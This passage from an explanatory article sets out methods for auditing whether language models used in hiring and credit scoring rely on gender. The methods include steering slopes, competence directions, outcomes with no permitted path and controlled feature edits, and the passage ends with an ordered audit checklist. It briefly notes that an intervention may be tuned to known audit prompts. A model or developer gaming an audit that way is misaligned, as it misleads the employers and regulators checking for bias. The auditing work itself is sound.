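The final jump, from 1.3 to 4.3 points, is suspiciously steep because the names on either side of it hardly differ in how strongly they indicate gender. Names that only one sex uses may be rarer, or more common in certain ethnic groups, and the model could be responding to rarity or ethnicity. Comparing names of similar popularity and origin would help separate these effects from the effect of gender.

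A second test asked whether steering disturbed the rest of the decision. For each variable, such as credit history, they computed the share of the variation in predictions that it explains:

*S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)*

where *y* is the prediction and *x* is the variable. Steering along the gender vector changed these shares by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that the gender direction contains little of the applicants' credit history.

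This doesn't show that the vector contains only gender. If the vector also included a stereotype about wealth that affected all applications alike, steering would shift every prediction by about the same amount and leave the shares unchanged. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that steering one concept in small language models also significantly changed the outputs of probes for unrelated concepts, even though the steered features had the expected effect on their own concepts.

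The validity tests also don't compare the gender vector with other vectors of the same length, so part of the slope may come from the vector's length rather than from gender.

### Testing an intermediate judgment

Another kind of audit looks for a step between the attribute and the decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* examined models' internal estimates of a person's competence. It averaged activations for sentences in which people claim long experience and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. It then steered three models along the resulting vector while they judged CVs for an IT job.

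| Model | Hired when steered towards novice | Hired without steering | Hired when steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

A hiring model should respond to competence, so these effects are not evidence of bias. They would contribute to bias if a woman's name lowered the model's estimate of her competence, and so her chance of an interview.

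In a separate task, users asked professional questions and mentioned their gender, race or income. The competence scores varied more between groups than the reading level of the answers did. The study's main text reports the same pattern for hiring, with different internal scores but equal hiring rates. But the appendix reports no significant differences between groups in the competence scores for CVs, so the hiring experiment doesn't establish a hidden bias.

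It doesn't rule one out either. Each hiring rate comes from 111 CVs, which in Gemma-2 2B gives an interval of roughly 9 points either way. Those intervals treat the groups as separate samples, although each name appeared on the same CVs. In that model, men's average competence scores were 35.05 and 35.07, and women's were 34.94 and 34.91. The gap between men and women is small, but more than half the gap between accepted and rejected candidates (35.07 against 34.84). A paired analysis could test whether the gender gap is real and whether it affects decisions.

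### Outcomes with no permitted path

Changing a name leaves most proxies untouched. Changing a college brings a proxy into the test, but a better college may legitimately improve an applicant's chances, so the total effect mixes permitted and forbidden parts. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, avoid this difficulty by measuring outcomes that the attribute has no permitted way to influence. If the permitted effect is zero, then

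*total effect = permitted effect + forbidden effect = forbidden effect*

and the auditor can measure the forbidden effect by changing the attribute and watching the outcome, without separating the routes.

They described a simulated user as either liking or disliking risk and as having no preference about colour, then asked whether the user would choose a bright phone case or a muted one. The answer could lean towards either case, but it shouldn't change with the user's attitude to risk.

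In five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, the supposedly irrelevant trait often affected the choice. Across 477 invented situations, which covered this pair of traits and one other pair (time preference and taste in sound), changing that trait shifted the choice by more than 15 points in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. The range fell to between 0% and 3.6% when the description instead stated a definite preference, so an auditor who tested only definite preferences would have missed the problem.

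The models could also report the neutral preference correctly while failing to act on it. In 515 of 800 tests on a new set of questions, the models reported the preference with at least 90% accuracy, but the choice still shifted by more than 15 points. Like the hiring explanations that never mentioned race, these reports would not have revealed what influenced the decision.

Ren and colleagues then looked for the route inside the models by stopping attention from carrying the description of risk to the parts of the text where the model compared the options. This reduced the unwanted shift by 72% to 88%. But the models used the same route for questions where the user's attitude to risk *should* matter. Blocking the most influential 20% of the attention heads reduced the average unwanted shift from 33 to 10 points, but left only 52% of the intended effect. Blocking all the heads left 3% of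 the intended effect.

An employer could use this method by pairing every applicant's CV with the same answer to a coding exercise. The model would see the CV but be told to grade only the code. The employer could then change the name, college and hobbies together. If the grade changed with the group these details suggested, a permitted effect of education could not explain it, because the model was told to grade only the code.

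The argument depends on choosing an outcome that the concept has no legitimate way to affect, and what counts as legitimate is a judgment about norms. If the employer expects better code from senior applicants and grades accordingly, experience may have a legitimate effect on the grade. A finding of no reliance also applies only to grading, so the same model might still favour men when it decides whom to interview.

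### Controls for edits that seem to work

A test of an intervention can mislead if it measures only whether the unwanted output became less likely. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied edits meant to stop models from revealing personal data. They trained three models on invented medical records and used sparse autoencoders to find features that seemed to represent names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses.

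In 17 of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data, editing the selected feature made the correct personal data clearly less likely. Fewer than 17 of these edits may have worked as intended, because the same measure was also used to select the features, and any large disturbance can make an exact phone number less likely.

The researchers therefore repeated each edit at the same tokens and with the same size, but in a random direction. They also checked whether the personal data dropped in the model's ranking of possible continuations. Only one of the 36 edits met all the criteria. It changed scores on three tests of general and medical knowledge by at most one point, whereas two edits that failed the criteria lowered such scores by 12 to 34 points.

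Random directions are sometimes too easy a comparison, as Minder and colleagues warned. In an early layer of Llama, the feature selected for names had a larger effect than random directions, but 14 of 20 directions taken from other learned features had an even larger effect.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether 150 features, chosen without using the probability of the personal data, carried the effect of seeing that data earlier in the text. They switched off each feature at the token just before the data. For 146 of them, the result was similar to that of editing a random direction, and in many cases neither edit changed much. A feature's activity near personal data is therefore poor evidence that the feature makes the model produce that data, although the effect could still pass through other tokens or through several features together.

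The same controls would help to show whether a fairness edit closed a gap by removing gender or merely by disrupting the model.

### Does steering sensitivity count as reliance?

The argument for treating a steering slope as evidence of reliance is that text tests can miss it, because nobody can list every phrase that suggests gender. If real applications differ along the gender direction and the decision responds to that direction, then the decisions depend on gender even if an auditor hasn't found the right words to swap. The results for names in credit scoring support this view. A regulator may also care about what could happen under a new prompt, in which case even a sensitivity that current inputs don't trigger is a risk.

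The opposing argument is that a slope measures only one of two necessary links. If the response is roughly linear,

*effect through the component = slope × shift that the attribute causes in the component*

Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of −5.1, but changing the stated gender lowered women's predicted risk by only 0.7 points. These results are consistent if the change in wording moves the activation by about 0.14 units on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the texts used to set the scale may not represent the applications in an actual audit. An auditor could check this by running male and female versions of the same applications and measuring how far the activation moves.

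In the competence study, steering Llama 3 8B towards "expert" raised its hiring rate. Yet without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly *higher* competence scores than those it accepted. Steering along that direction can change the model's decisions, but its ordinary decisions apparently depend mostly on something else.

Slopes also vary with the context. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that the effect of a small push is the product of how strongly the output scores respond, how much room the context leaves for the concept's words to become more likely, and how well the push lines up with those words. For a choice between yes and no, their formula reduces to

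*change in P(yes) ≈ p(1 − p) × change in the score for yes relative to no*

where *p* is the current probability of yes. The same internal push moves an applicant at 50% about five times as far as one at 95%. A model that rejects almost everyone can therefore have a small slope that grows when the employer relaxes the cutoff.

Across 50 concepts and four models, Shafran and Geva found that directions based on mean differences had 90% more influence on the output scores than random directions of the same length. Because random directions still had about half as much influence, we should expect some sensitivity along a gender direction even if gender plays no special part in the decision.

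*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a direction found by steering as a control handle. Showing that the model normally uses this direction requires more evidence than showing that steering with it works, for example evidence that the direction has the same effect in other settings and affects only the intended concept.

The sceptics have the stronger argument when the claim is about use, because use concerns how the model handles ordinary inputs. A slope shows that the model can rely on gender, which is a good reason to look for realistic inputs that make it do so. The auditor can measure reliance more directly by replacing the gender component in Maria's run with its value from Martin's. If this changes the decision, and a control edit of the same size doesn't, the model is probably using the component.

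### An order of tests

| Test | What the auditor changes | What the auditor measures | What a positive result shows | What a negative result can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | A name or another signal in the text | Gap in decisions and number of mismatches | The signal affects decisions on these inputs | Other signals, contexts and small gaps |
| Sensitivity audit | Strength of a gender or race vector | Slope of the output | Decisions can respond to the vector | Other directions and layers |
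| Intermediate judgment | The attribute, then the internal judgment | Shift in the judgment and in the decision | A possible route, if both links hold at natural size | Routes that bypass the judgment |
| Outcome with no permitted path | The attribute and its proxies together | Total effect on the outcome | A forbidden effect, if the norm is right | Bias in other outcomes |
| Edit with matched controls | The selected direction, then comparable ones | Difference between their effects | An effect specific to the selected direction | Copies and backup routes |

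When a developer says that a hiring model knows an applicant's gender but doesn't use it, an employer can test the claim in this order:

1. Check that gender is readable. Train new probes on the finished model's activations, including any edit that runs during decisions. If strong probes fail, the developer may have erased the attribute, at least at the layers tested.

2. Check that the model can still use gender for legitimate tasks. It should do these, such as choosing a pronoun from a first name, about as well as it did before the intervention. A probe alone can't establish this.

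3. Look for an effect in matched pairs, using many names and a tolerance fixed in advance. Report the gap for each type of job, and compare the number of mismatches with the number that a change of name within the same gender produces. If the interval extends beyond the tolerance, the claim remains unproven even if the gap isn't significant.

4. Repeat the test with proxies such as colleges, hobbies and dialect, after removing the name. This is necessary because a proxy can affect the decision either through an inferred gender or directly. Where a proxy also has a permitted effect, add an outcome with no permitted path, such as the grade for a fixed coding exercise. A sensitivity audit can help here by identifying CVs with a strong gender signal that nobody had thought to test.

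5. Repeat the third and fourth steps in new contexts. Add realistic details about the company, tighten the cutoff, and compare yes-or-no decisions with scores and rankings. Include prompts that the developer has never seen, since the developer may have tuned the intervention to the known ones. After any change to the model's weights or to the prompt it uses for decisions, start again from the first step.
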